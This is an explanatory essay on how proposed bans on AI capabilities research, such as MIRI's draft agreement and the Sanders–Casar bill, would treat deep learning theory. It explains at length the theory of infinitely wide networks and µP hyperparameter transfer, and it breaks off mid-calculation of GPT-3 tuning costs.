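# Deep learning theory under a ban on AI capabilities research

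## What a ban on AI research would cover, and what deep learning theory is

Deep learning theory is mathematical and scientific work that explains or predicts how neural networks train and perform. Neural networks are the programs behind current AI systems such as chatbots and image generators. Engineers learned to build them long before anyone could explain why they work. Some proposals to halt the development of the most advanced AI would restrict research as well as computing power, so anyone drafting such a ban has to decide whether it covers deep learning theory.

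Deep learning theory has changed practice in at least one case, which makes it harder to decide whether a ban should cover it. Theorists studied neural networks with infinitely wide layers, which cannot be built but are simpler to analyze mathematically. This work led to the maximal update parametrization (µP), a rule that lets engineers find good training settings on a small network and use them on a very large one, making large training runs cheaper to set up. Drafters who want to stop training from getting cheaper therefore have a reason to restrict such work, though others may want to leave it alone to protect basic science.

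### Networks, training and computation

A neural network turns an input, such as a stretch of text coded as numbers, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It consists of layers, which are made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable coefficients called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer with a table of weights W turns a list of numbers x into φ(Wx), where φ is the fixed function. A layer's width is the number of units in it. A layer of width n that takes its input from another layer of width n has n² weights, so doubling both widths quadruples the number of weights.

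Training is the process that sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The training program feeds the network examples, measures its error with a formula called the loss (L), and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. Then it moves each weight a little in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of L with respect to that weight)

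The number η is the learning rate. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the error can grow without limit. A rate that is too small wastes computation on steps that barely change anything. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training rather than one the network learns from data. The size of the initial random weights is another. Engineers usually choose hyperparameters by training with several values and keeping the best, and each value they try requires its own training run. In a conventionally set up network, the best learning rate shifts as the width grows, so a value that worked on a small network can fail on a large one. µP is a rule for rescaling the settings that removes most of this shift.

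Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Each weight is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when a token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the network, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the weights. This gives a common rule of thumb: total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens. A network with 10 billion weights trained on 170 billion tokens needs about 10^22 FLOP, and one with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 10^24.

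With a better network design, better data or better training settings, the same number of FLOP yields a more capable system, or fewer FLOP yield an equally capable one. A cap on FLOP does not stop this algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, after one year a run at the cap would match what had taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. That is about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

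The trend also makes hardware monitoring less effective. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of threefold annual gains, the same chips would reach the same capability in about four weeks. Average trends can also understate the danger, since progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 according to the same 2024 estimates, or nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Scher and colleagues add that a method outside deep learning might need far less computation than people assume when setting a cap. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but propose it anyway, because capabilities could still rise through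 research if only computation were limited.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors wrote the fullest draft of such a ban. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They published the draft in November 2025 as an example for governments to work from. Its fifteen articles would bind a coalition led by the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and keep the definitions current. The aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

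The agreement would limit training by the amount of computation used. Developers could carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to report the run in advance, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the Technical Body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Groups of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in declared and monitored facilities.

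These limits would hardly affect a theorist. A single H100 running for a day at half its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a two-hundredth of the level at which monitoring begins, and many experiments in deep learning theory need no more than that. But the limits would make some theory more valuable to developers. Article II counts large-scale hyperparameter searches as training runs when they update a network's weights, so a developer who had to search at full size would use up scarce, supervised computation on trials. With a rule such as µP, the developer could search on small networks, below 10^22 FLOP and without approval, and keep the supervised run for the final model.

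The agreement could restrict deep learning theory through Article VIII, on restricted research. The article covers certain improvements in training methods, certain methods for spreading training across many sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the Technical Body called Research Controls would classify all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prevent banned research, and no party to the agreement may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. If Research Controls banned a topic in theory, lecturers could no longer teach it and journals could no longer publish it.

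Two further provisions would add to the pressure. Training runs in the monitored band may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, so a new training rule could not be used in medium-sized runs until the Technical Body approved it, even if the research behind it was legal. Article IX would have each government create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields adjacent to restricted research, penalise violations and set up secure channels for reporting "inadvertent discoveries". The drafters evidently expect some people to arrive at restricted results without looking for them. Theorists seem likely to do so, because someone trying to explain why training behaves as it does may not know beforehand whether the explanation will reveal a more efficient way to train.

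### Two wordings of Article VIII

The article exists in two versions, which differ in how much research they would cover. One is the current text of *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superintelligence. The other is in the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues.

| Matter | Book website | November 2025 paper |
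|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements for general-purpose systems that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
| Distributed training | All distributed or decentralised methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would permit superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that developers design to evade the thresholds |
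| Approaches other than machine learning | Restricted as a category | Restricted only if they would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Specific applications | No carve-out | Permitted and encouraged, if they do not advance general capabilities |
| Theory | No provision | No provision |

The website's wording restricts any work that makes AI development more efficient, however small the gain. Suppose a theorist derives a better schedule for lowering the learning rate during training, and it saves one per cent of the cost of a frontier run. That work would be restricted. It would presumably be allowed under the paper's wording, because a one per cent saving is not dramatic.

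Scher and colleagues attach no figure to "dramatically." They defend their FLOP thresholds by arguing that numbers prevent disputes over qualitative language, yet Article VIII relies on qualitative language. The narrower wording also fits poorly with their case for restricting research, because they worry about small gains that accumulate slowly as well as sudden jumps. Ten independent improvements that each cut computation by a tenth would together reduce it almost threefold, a full year of progress on the trend they cite, but on a natural reading the wording would restrict none of them.

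Their commentary on the article suggests the broader reading, describing a ban on any research with a chance of making training more efficient, with no adverb to limit it. Because the article and its commentary differ, a negotiator could cite the paper in support of either reading. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary*, a plain-language account of the agreement, keeps the narrower wording, so that version is best read as the institute's current proposal.

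Neither version contains a provision on theory. The paper's exemption covers applications: medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. This is little use to theorists, whose results are more valuable the more general they are. A result about how training changes with width applies both to a network that reads X-rays and to one that writes software, so it would be odd to call it research on a specific application. The opening of the paper's article might protect theory, because it restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Much theory does neither, and under this wording it would remain unrestricted without any exemption. But the protection depends on the consequences of a piece of work, which are often unclear when the work begins. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division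 where the boundary lies, and the division could also move it. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could move it immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council (at first the United States and China) would have to agree.

An older draft treaty, built around a global cap on computation, relies even more on consequences. It defines "algorithmic improvement" only by its results, as any advance in algorithms, methods, architectures or techniques that reduces the computation, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. The advance could begin as a theorem or as tinkering. µP would count, since it reduces the computation needed to find settings. But no article of the treaty forbids algorithmic improvement. Instead, the treaty provides for a review of the thresholds at least once a year, on the assumption that dangerous systems will need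 less computation as methods improve. Theorists could publish what they liked, and the amount of computation developers were allowed to use would shrink in response. The drawback is that the cap would have to keep falling towards the scale of ordinary computers, which is why MIRI's drafters chose to restrict research.

### Bills in the United States and Britain

Legislators have so far targeted AI systems more than methods. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Congress*, a Food & Water Watch petition supporting the bill, lists it as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. The sponsors' outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.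 It sets a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The outline has no item on research into algorithms.

Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that it also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or to speed it up greatly. This trait concerns research done by a machine, and a mathematician who proves a theorem about wide networks has not thereby developed a system with any of the six. The risk for theorists is that a prosecutor might argue that working out a training recipe for a forbidden system counts as taking part in "developing" it. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as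 well as intentional ones, which gives that worry some substance for theorists who work closely with AI companies, though much less for others.

The bill would also affect theorists indirectly. Schlangen points out that, by the sponsors' own account, current models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Theorists who use such models to search for proofs or run experiments would lose them, even though their own work would remain lawful.

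Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had done little to rein in the industry. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Casar has spoken of a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would come closer to restricting research than a ban on finished systems does. Its effect on theory would depend on whether it covered people who improve training methods or only AI that does so.

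Britain also has a bill, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes both it and the American bill as bans on superintelligent AI. None of the texts discussed here had put a ban on AI research into force by early December 2026. The MIRI agreement has no parties, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist. For now, how a ban would treat theory is a question of drafting, and the wording is still easy to change.

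### The kinds of deep learning theory

A drafter who wanted to exempt deep learning theory would need to know what it covers, which is several different activities. Some theorists study expressive power, proving which functions a network of a given depth and width can represent. Others study optimisation, and try to explain why small downhill steps reach a low error even in an enormous number of dimensions, and which step sizes keep training stable. A large literature on generalisation asks why a network with more weights than training examples, which could memorise them, often predicts well on new examples. Theorists of the infinite-width limit replace the real network with the simplified object it approaches as its layers widen, so that they can calculate how training will proceed instead of running it. Theory also includes work on scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's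 error from its size, data and training computation, especially where researchers try to derive the formulas rather than only fit them. Other theorists study toy networks, such as ones without the function φ, whose training equations they can sometimes solve exactly, to learn in what order a network picks up the patterns in its data. The methods range from strict proof through the approximate calculations of physicists to experiments on small networks, and all of them aim to produce explanations or predictions. Some of this work is much more useful to engineers than the rest. They can set a learning rate using a formula for how the best rate changes with width, but they have no immediate use for a proof that some network can represent a certain function.

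## How the theory of very wide networks yields a training recipe

The formula that relates the best learning rate to width came from the study of infinitely wide networks. Theorists study these networks because they are easier to analyze, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of following every molecule. Training a network of ordinary size changes millions of weights at once, and each change depends on the others, so no one can follow the process exactly with pen and paper. But each unit adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before it, and when that layer is very wide, the sum behaves in simple ways.

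How such a sum grows depends on whether its terms are related. If n numbers of about the same size have random, unrelated signs, the positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and the sum grows only as √n. If they tend to have the same sign, the sum grows as n. For 256 numbers of size 1, the two totals are about 16 and 256, and for 4,096 numbers they are about 64 and 4,096. Both kinds of sum occur in a neural network. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a plain-language account of the research, explains that the initial weights are random, while the changes that training makes to them come from the data and are correlated with it. Initial weights and training updates therefore have to shrink at different rates as a network widens, and most of µP consists of working out those rates.

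### The neural tangent kernel

Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a random network with one hidden layer approaches a well-understood statistical object, a Gaussian process, as the layer widens. His result described networks before training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what happens during it. They looked at how a small training step on one example, x′, changes the network's output on another example, x. This depends on how far the two outputs are sensitive to the same weights:

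K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope of the output at x) × (slope of the output at x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel. Where it is large, whatever the network learns from x′ also moves its answer for x.

In a real network the kernel depends on the random initial weights, and it changes as training moves them. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers widen, the kernel approaches a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. This function depends only on the depth of the network, the choice of φ and the variance of the initial weights. Mathematicians can then solve the training equations. With a squared-error loss, the error splits into separate components, and each shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If the kernel is also positive definite, training is certain to reach the lowest possible error on the training data. Such guarantees are hard to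 obtain for real networks, because the loss is a very irregular function of the weights.

The simplification leaves out the learning of features, which are patterns in the input that hidden units respond to, such as an edge in an image. At width n, training changes the value that each hidden unit passes on by only about 1/√n. Together these changes are enough to alter the output, but in the infinite-width limit the hidden layers keep computing the random features they started with. Theorists call this the lazy or kernel regime. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, that practical networks often operate far from this regime because their internal representations adapt to the task during training.

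Feature learning matters for language models because developers first train them on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt them to particular uses. This works only if pretraining produces useful features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that in the neural tangent limit, pretraining is no better than random initial weights when someone later fits a new output layer to a new task. They also computed the limit for Word2Vec, an early program that learns a list of numbers to represent each word. The representations of American cities and states came out essentially random. In an infinitely wide network that could learn features, cities and states separated into distinct groups, and ordinary finite networks came closer to that result the wider they were. The neural tangent kernel therefore describes a real mathematical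 limit, but that limit leaves out the feature learning that makes deep learning useful.

### Which scaling rules let a network learn features

Yang and Hu, both then at Microsoft, showed that infinite width was not to blame. The trouble came from how the weights and learning rates were scaled on the way to infinity. To study all the reasonable ways of scaling them together, they described each one by three kinds of exponent:

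- Each layer's weights are W = n^(−a) × w, where training adjusts w and the multiplier n^(−a) stays fixed.
- The initial values of w are random with variance n^(−2b), which gives them a typical size of n^(−b).
- The learning rate is η × n^(−c), where η does not depend on width.

The exponents a and b can differ between layers, while c is the same for the whole network. Yang and Hu call any choice of these exponents an abc-parametrization. The conventional setup and the one Jacot and colleagues used are both abc-parametrizations.

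A small example shows what goes wrong with the conventional choices. Take a network without the function φ, and look at one square hidden layer. It receives n numbers h, each of about size 1, and passes its results to n output weights v. In the conventional setup the output weights start at a size of about 1/√n, which keeps the initial output near size 1. Now take one step of plain gradient descent on the hidden layer alone. The output changes by

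−η × e × (v₁² + … + vₙ²) × (h₁² + … + hₙ²)

where e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The squares of the output weights add up to about 1 and the squares of the inputs to about n, so the output moves by about η × n. The same learning rate moves it sixteen times as far at width 4,096 as at width 256. In a wide enough network, one step sends the numbers out of the range that the computer can represent.

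Cutting the learning rate in proportion to 1/n prevents the blow-up, but the features of a very wide network then barely change, as in the neural tangent limit. The step changes each value that leaves the hidden layer by about η × e × n times the matching output weight. With η proportional to 1/n, this change is only about the size of the output weight, 1/√n, so it vanishes as the network widens. Yang and Hu proved that, at every depth, a very wide network trained by gradient descent in the conventional setup either blows up or learns no features.

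Their remedy is to keep the learning rate constant and start with smaller output weights, of size 1/n instead of 1/√n. The squares of the output weights then add up to 1/n, and the output and the hidden values each move by about η, whatever the width. The slopes for the input layer's weights are only of size 1/n, so that layer would hardly move, and they raise its effective learning rate by a factor of n to correct this. With both changes, the conventional setup becomes µP.

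For the general case, Yang and Hu worked out a single number, r, such that training changes the values in the last hidden layer by about n^(−r). Writing a′ and b′ for the exponents of the output layer,

r = min(a′ + b′, 2a′ + c) + c − 1 + m

where m is the smallest value of 2a among the earlier layers, with 1 added for the input layer. A negative r means that the hidden values blow up. If r is positive, they stop changing as the network widens, and if it is zero the network learns features at every width.

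| Scaling rule | a (input, hidden, output) | b (input, hidden, output) | c | r | Result in a very wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, constant learning rate | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 0 | −1 | Blows up |
| Conventional, learning rate cut as 1/n | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | ½ | Stable, learns no features |
| Neural tangent | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | ½ | Stable, learns no features |
| µP | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | Stable, every layer learns features |

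Stability also requires two conditions on the output layer. Some stable rules are useless because the output never changes. Yang and Hu proved that every other stable rule either learns features or behaves like training with a fixed kernel, but never both. Several rules learn features in some layers, but only µP lets every layer change as much as it can without a blow-up, hence the name "maximal update".

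The proof relies on Tensor Programs, a technique Yang had developed in earlier papers. The theorist writes out an entire training run as a list of matrix multiplications and unit-by-unit functions, then applies a theorem that gives the statistical distribution of the values at each line as width goes to infinity. The classification assumes that φ is smooth and of one of two common types, and that the number of training steps stays fixed as width grows. The purpose of the work was explanatory. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that Yang and Hu originally derived µP to study feature learning in the infinite-width limit.

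### Why the hidden-layer learning rate shrinks as 1/n

Developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its variants rather than plain gradient descent. Adam is an optimizer, a procedure for turning slopes into weight changes. It divides each weight's slope by a running measure of the slope's recent size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its slope is steep or shallow. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI derived µP for Adam.

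A hidden unit receives n inputs and computes the sum

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to s. The slope with respect to the first weight is then δ × x₁, the slope with respect to the second is δ × x₂, and so on. Suppose that δ is positive. Adam lowers each weight by about η where the input is positive, and raises it by about η where the input is negative. Either way, the product of the weight change and the input is −η times the size of the input. All n products therefore have the same sign, and they add up instead of cancelling:

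change in s ≈ −η × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ −η × n × (average size of an input)

To keep the change in s the same at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n.

Suppose the inputs have an average size of 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.001. At width 256, one step changes the sum by 0.001 × 256 × 0.8, or about 0.2, which is moderate for a number whose usual size is about 1. At width 4,096, the same learning rate changes the sum by about 3.3, much more than its usual size, and later layers compound the error. Because the width is 16 times larger, µP divides the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625, and the change is about 0.2 again. Yang and colleagues used these two widths when they tuned a 40-million-weight network to choose the settings for a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3.

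The products all have the same sign only if the network is given the same example again. On a new example, some will have the opposite sign. But if the new inputs are correlated with the old ones, the sum still has a nonzero average and grows in proportion to n. Without this correlation, it would grow only as √n, and the learning rate would need to shrink only as 1/√n. Theorists call this correlation the alignment between weight updates and inputs, and µP assumes that it is strong.

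The initial weights follow a different rule because they are random. A sum of n random terms grows as √n, so initial weights of size 1/√n keep s near size 1. Going from width 256 to 4,096 reduces the size of the initial weights by a factor of 4, from 1/16 to 1/64, and the learning rate by a factor of 16. Each weight in the wider network therefore moves less, even relative to its initial size, but there are more weights, so the combined effect of their changes is the same.

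### The rules for each layer

The same reasoning gives a rule for every layer. The table shows how the settings depend on the width n, leaving out constants that engineers tune.

| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate with Adam | Learning rate with plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Constant | η | η × n |
| Hidden | 1/n | η/n | η |
| Output | 1/n² | η/n | η/n |

The conventional setup uses one learning rate for all layers and an initial variance of 1/n in the output layer. Under µP with Adam, widening a network from 256 to 4,096 leaves the input layer's settings unchanged and divides the learning rates of the hidden and output layers by 16. It also divides the initial variance by 16 in the hidden layers and by 256 in the output layer.

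The input layer is different because its units do not add up n terms. In a language model this layer, called the embedding, is a table with one list of numbers for each token, and the network looks up the list it needs. Widening the network makes the lists longer but adds no terms to any sum. Output units do add up n terms, so their updates have to shrink as 1/n. Their initial weights also start at size 1/n, for the reason shown in the gradient descent example. The two learning-rate columns differ because plain gradient descent uses the raw slopes, which depend on width. In a hidden layer under µP the slopes are already of size 1/n, so a constant learning rate produces updates of the right size.

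Transformers need one more change, to attention, the mechanism that compares lists of d numbers called queries and keys by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The usual design divides the total by √d because the total grows as √d when queries and keys are unrelated. After some training they are correlated and the total grows as d, so µP divides by d.

An engineer cannot get the same result by adjusting a single learning rate. Yang and colleagues measured how the parts of a conventional transformer change over the first few steps of Adam. The outputs and attention scores changed more in wider networks, but the embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. In a wide network, a learning rate low enough to control the outputs would leave the embeddings almost untrained.

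Yang and colleagues also use a simple analogy to explain why correct scaling lets settings transfer between widths. Suppose the sum of n random numbers is multiplied by a factor k, and some score depends on the result. The sum grows as √n, so the best k shrinks as n grows. If k is written as α/√n, the best α stays roughly constant once n is large. An α of 2 means a k of 0.2 for a hundred numbers and 0.02 for ten thousand, so reusing 0.2 for the larger set would make k ten times too big, while reusing α would be about right. The learning rate in µP corresponds to α. When Yang and colleagues trained small image classifiers in the conventional way, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. With µP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

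### One training run in several forms

The µP row in the table of exponents does not look like the table of rules by layer, although both describe the same method. This is possible because there is more than one way to write down the same training run. Suppose a program stores a layer's weights as a fixed multiplier A times adjustable numbers of initial size B, and trains those numbers at learning rate C. Yang and colleagues show that for any positive number θ, the network produces exactly the same outputs at every step if the programmer makes these replacements:

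- A becomes A × θ.
- B becomes B ÷ θ.
- C becomes C ÷ θ with Adam, or C ÷ θ² with plain gradient descent.

The initial weights are the product of A and B, and θ cancels in that product. With Adam, each step moves the adjustable numbers by about C ÷ θ, and the larger multiplier makes this a change of A × C in the actual weights. With plain gradient descent, the larger multiplier also makes every slope θ times steeper, so the learning rate must be divided by θ a second time. The result for Adam assumes that the small constant that prevents division by zero in its formula is negligible.

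In the table of rules, the output layer of a network of width 4,096 has no multiplier, initial weights of size 1/4,096 and a learning rate of η/4,096. Setting θ to 1/4,096 gives it a multiplier of 1/4,096, initial weights of size 1 and a learning rate of η. Apart from rounding, the two programs would train the same network, though they might look like different methods. Yang and Hu used this symmetry to show that the mean-field parametrization, an older scaling rule for networks with one hidden layer, was µP in another form.

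Because of the symmetry, an engineer can always set the multipliers to 1. µP then consists of a learning rate and an initial weight size for each layer, plus the divisor in attention. A parametrization specifies how settings change with width, but it does not fix their values at any one width. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing a base width at which µP and the conventional setup are identical, so that they differ only at other widths. The code for a single training run may therefore show no sign of the theory behind its settings, which would make an inspector's job harder.

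### What theorists have proved

Yang and colleagues published the recipe with a free software package that lets engineers apply it without knowing the theory. No one had yet proved that the best learning rate converges to a fixed value as a µP network widens. The classification of scaling rules was a theorem, but the step from there to transferable settings was an informal argument supported by experiments. The argument was that under µP every layer's learning rate affects training at every width, including in the infinite-width limit, while any other feature-learning rule leaves some layer at its initial weights in that limit. That layer's learning rate matters in a real network but has no effect in the limit, so the limit cannot be used to find the best rate.

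A proof for a simplified case came more than three years later. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP*, considered networks of any depth without the function φ, with only the hidden layers trained, by plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss. The output of such a network after any number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate. After one step, all the terms beyond the linear one vanish as the width grows, and the best learning rate can be calculated directly. For a single training example with inputs of typical size 1, it is 1/D, where D is the number of hidden layers. With ten hidden layers, the best rate approaches 0.1 as the network widens, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Hayou also proved that, as width grows, the best one-step rate falls to zero in the conventional setup and grows without limit in the neural tangent setup.

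From the second step on, the higher terms no longer vanish and there is no simple formula. Hayou still proved that, for any given number of steps, the best rate converges to a fixed value above zero as width grows, provided that the error in the limit has a single lowest point. In experiments, learning rates also transferred in Adam-trained networks with φ. The proof does not cover these networks, but Hayou expects it can be extended, probably with different mathematical tools. In October 2026, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* still cited this result for linear networks as the first formal proof of transfer across width, and mentioned none for the networks that companies train.

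Other parts of the theory do apply to practical networks. Yang and Littwin extended the classification to Adam and similar optimizers in *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023). *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) restates µP as a condition on the size of each weight matrix and of its updates, and proves that µP is the only stable rule that satisfies it, for a class of networks that includes transformers. These theorems are about which rules keep every layer learning, and they do not prove that the best settings converge. They are also about width. Yang and colleagues' evidence for transferring settings across depth, batch size or training length was experimental.

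A ban on rigorous proofs about training would not have kept the µP recipe from engineers. They could use it once they had a scaling argument and experiments to back it up, and Hayou's later proof added no new settings.

### Why the best settings settle so early

Even a general proof of convergence would not explain why the best settings converge at a much smaller width than performance does. Yang and colleagues raised this puzzle but could not solve it. The recipe depends on this gap, because the small network must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, yet still perform well short of the large network, or there would be no point in training the large one.

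Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) define fast transfer precisely in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. Suppose the gap in error between a well-tuned network of width n and an infinitely wide one shrinks as n^(−p), and the distance between their best settings shrinks as n^(−q). Near its lowest point, the error rises with the square of the distance from the best setting, so the penalty for using the small network's settings on the large one shrinks as n^(−2q). Transfer is fast if the penalty shrinks faster than the gap, which means 2q > p. If p and q are both 1, a network four times as wide has a quarter of the gap and a sixteenth of the penalty. If q is only ½, both fall to a quarter. They proved that tuning a small network and then training a large one eventually gives better results than tuning the large one directly with the same total computation if and only if transfer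 is fast.

µP does not guarantee fast transfer. In one of their examples, a network with a single hidden layer learned an artificial function under µP, and the best learning rate jumped abruptly at width 8,192. Anyone who had tuned a narrower network would have chosen a clearly worse rate for a wider one. To explain why language models behave better, Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that most of the fall in error comes from changes to the weights in a few directions. These changes are nearly the same at every width, and they determine the best learning rate. The remaining directions account for the advantage of wider networks but hardly affect which rate is best. Measurements on transformers of several widths fit this picture when the optimizer is Adam. With a newer optimizer called Muon, the improvement is spread over many more directions. The explanation is plausible, but it has not been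 proved.

### Where the assumptions fail

Kalra and Barkeshli say existing theory doesn't adequately explain why µP works so well, because real training runs violate several of its assumptions. The theory lets width go to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed, but real runs have far more steps than units in a layer. It assumes a fixed dataset, but developers usually give larger models more data. It also assumes full alignment between updates and inputs, but measurements show that alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete.

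A different alignment assumption can change the recipe. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) studied transformers that rescale their weights and internal values to a fixed length. They found only partial alignment, and derived a learning rate for hidden layers that shrinks as n^(−3/4), midway between the rules for full alignment and none. Going from width 256 to 4,096 then divides the learning rate by 8, instead of by 16 as under full alignment. In their experiments, this rule transferred somewhat better than µP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which µP's benefit appeared mainly early in training and lasted longer only if engineers also adjusted weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero.

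Kalra and Barkeshli also tested which parts of µP produce its benefits. They compared it with a version of the conventional setup in which every layer's learning rate shrinks as 1/n. For a GPT-style transformer trained with a variant of Adam, the two setups differ in four ways, and they tried all sixteen combinations. Nearly all the advantage came from the embedding layer, whose learning rate stays constant under µP. Keeping that rate constant in the conventional setup gave transfer about as good as µP's, while reducing it in µP brought back the instabilities. This fits what Yang and colleagues found about embeddings in 2022, but it suggests that engineers could have gotten most of the benefit from a single change, which they might have discovered by trial and error.

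Engineers had already found parts of the recipe. GPT-3's developers used Adam and lowered the learning rate for larger models. Google's developers trained T5 models ranging from 220 million to 11 billion weights with the same settings, using an optimizer called Adafactor. Yang and colleagues suggest that this was possible partly because Adafactor scales each update to the size of the weights. The change to a single weight therefore shrinks as 1/√n, part of the way to the 1/n that µP requires.

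## What hyperparameter transfer has saved in practice

Measuring what µP has saved requires comparing it with what engineers would have done without it, and most published experiments make only part of that comparison. The first of these experiments appeared in *Tensor Programs V*, a NeurIPS 2021 paper expanded in 2022. Five of its ten authors worked at Microsoft and five at OpenAI. They called the paper the "first major practical payoff" of the theory in the earlier Tensor Programs papers, and Microsoft announced that the technique could speed up research on GPT-3 and perhaps on larger successors.

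### The first experiments

In the best-controlled test, which was small, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing settings for a translation network with 40 million weights, giving each the same amount of computation. One method tried five combinations of settings on the network itself. The other tried 64 combinations on a copy a quarter as wide, with 4 million weights, and used µP to carry the best one over to the full network. Yang and colleagues repeated each search 25 times because a random search can find good settings by luck.

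The median BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer. A quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or lower, compared with 35.27 or lower for transfer. Transfer helped mostly by reducing the risk of a poor result from an unlucky search. The software's default settings scored 35.40, about as well as either method, presumably because other people had already tuned them heavily. When the researchers copied the small network's settings without µP, training diverged, meaning that the error grew out of control.

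They then used a single network of 13 million weights to tune two versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The two versions have 110 million and 350 million weights. They tried 256 combinations of six settings on the small network, training it for a tenth of the usual number of steps each time. Each trial took about 1/220 of the compute needed to train the larger version, BERT-large, so the whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the new settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 86.3% to 87.0%. Using the published settings would have avoided this search, but someone else had already had to search for those settings.

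The largest test was the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. The researchers tuned a 40-million-weight copy in 467 trials, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion. The final run used 300 billion tokens. Since training cost is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, they estimated the relative cost of the search as

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.07

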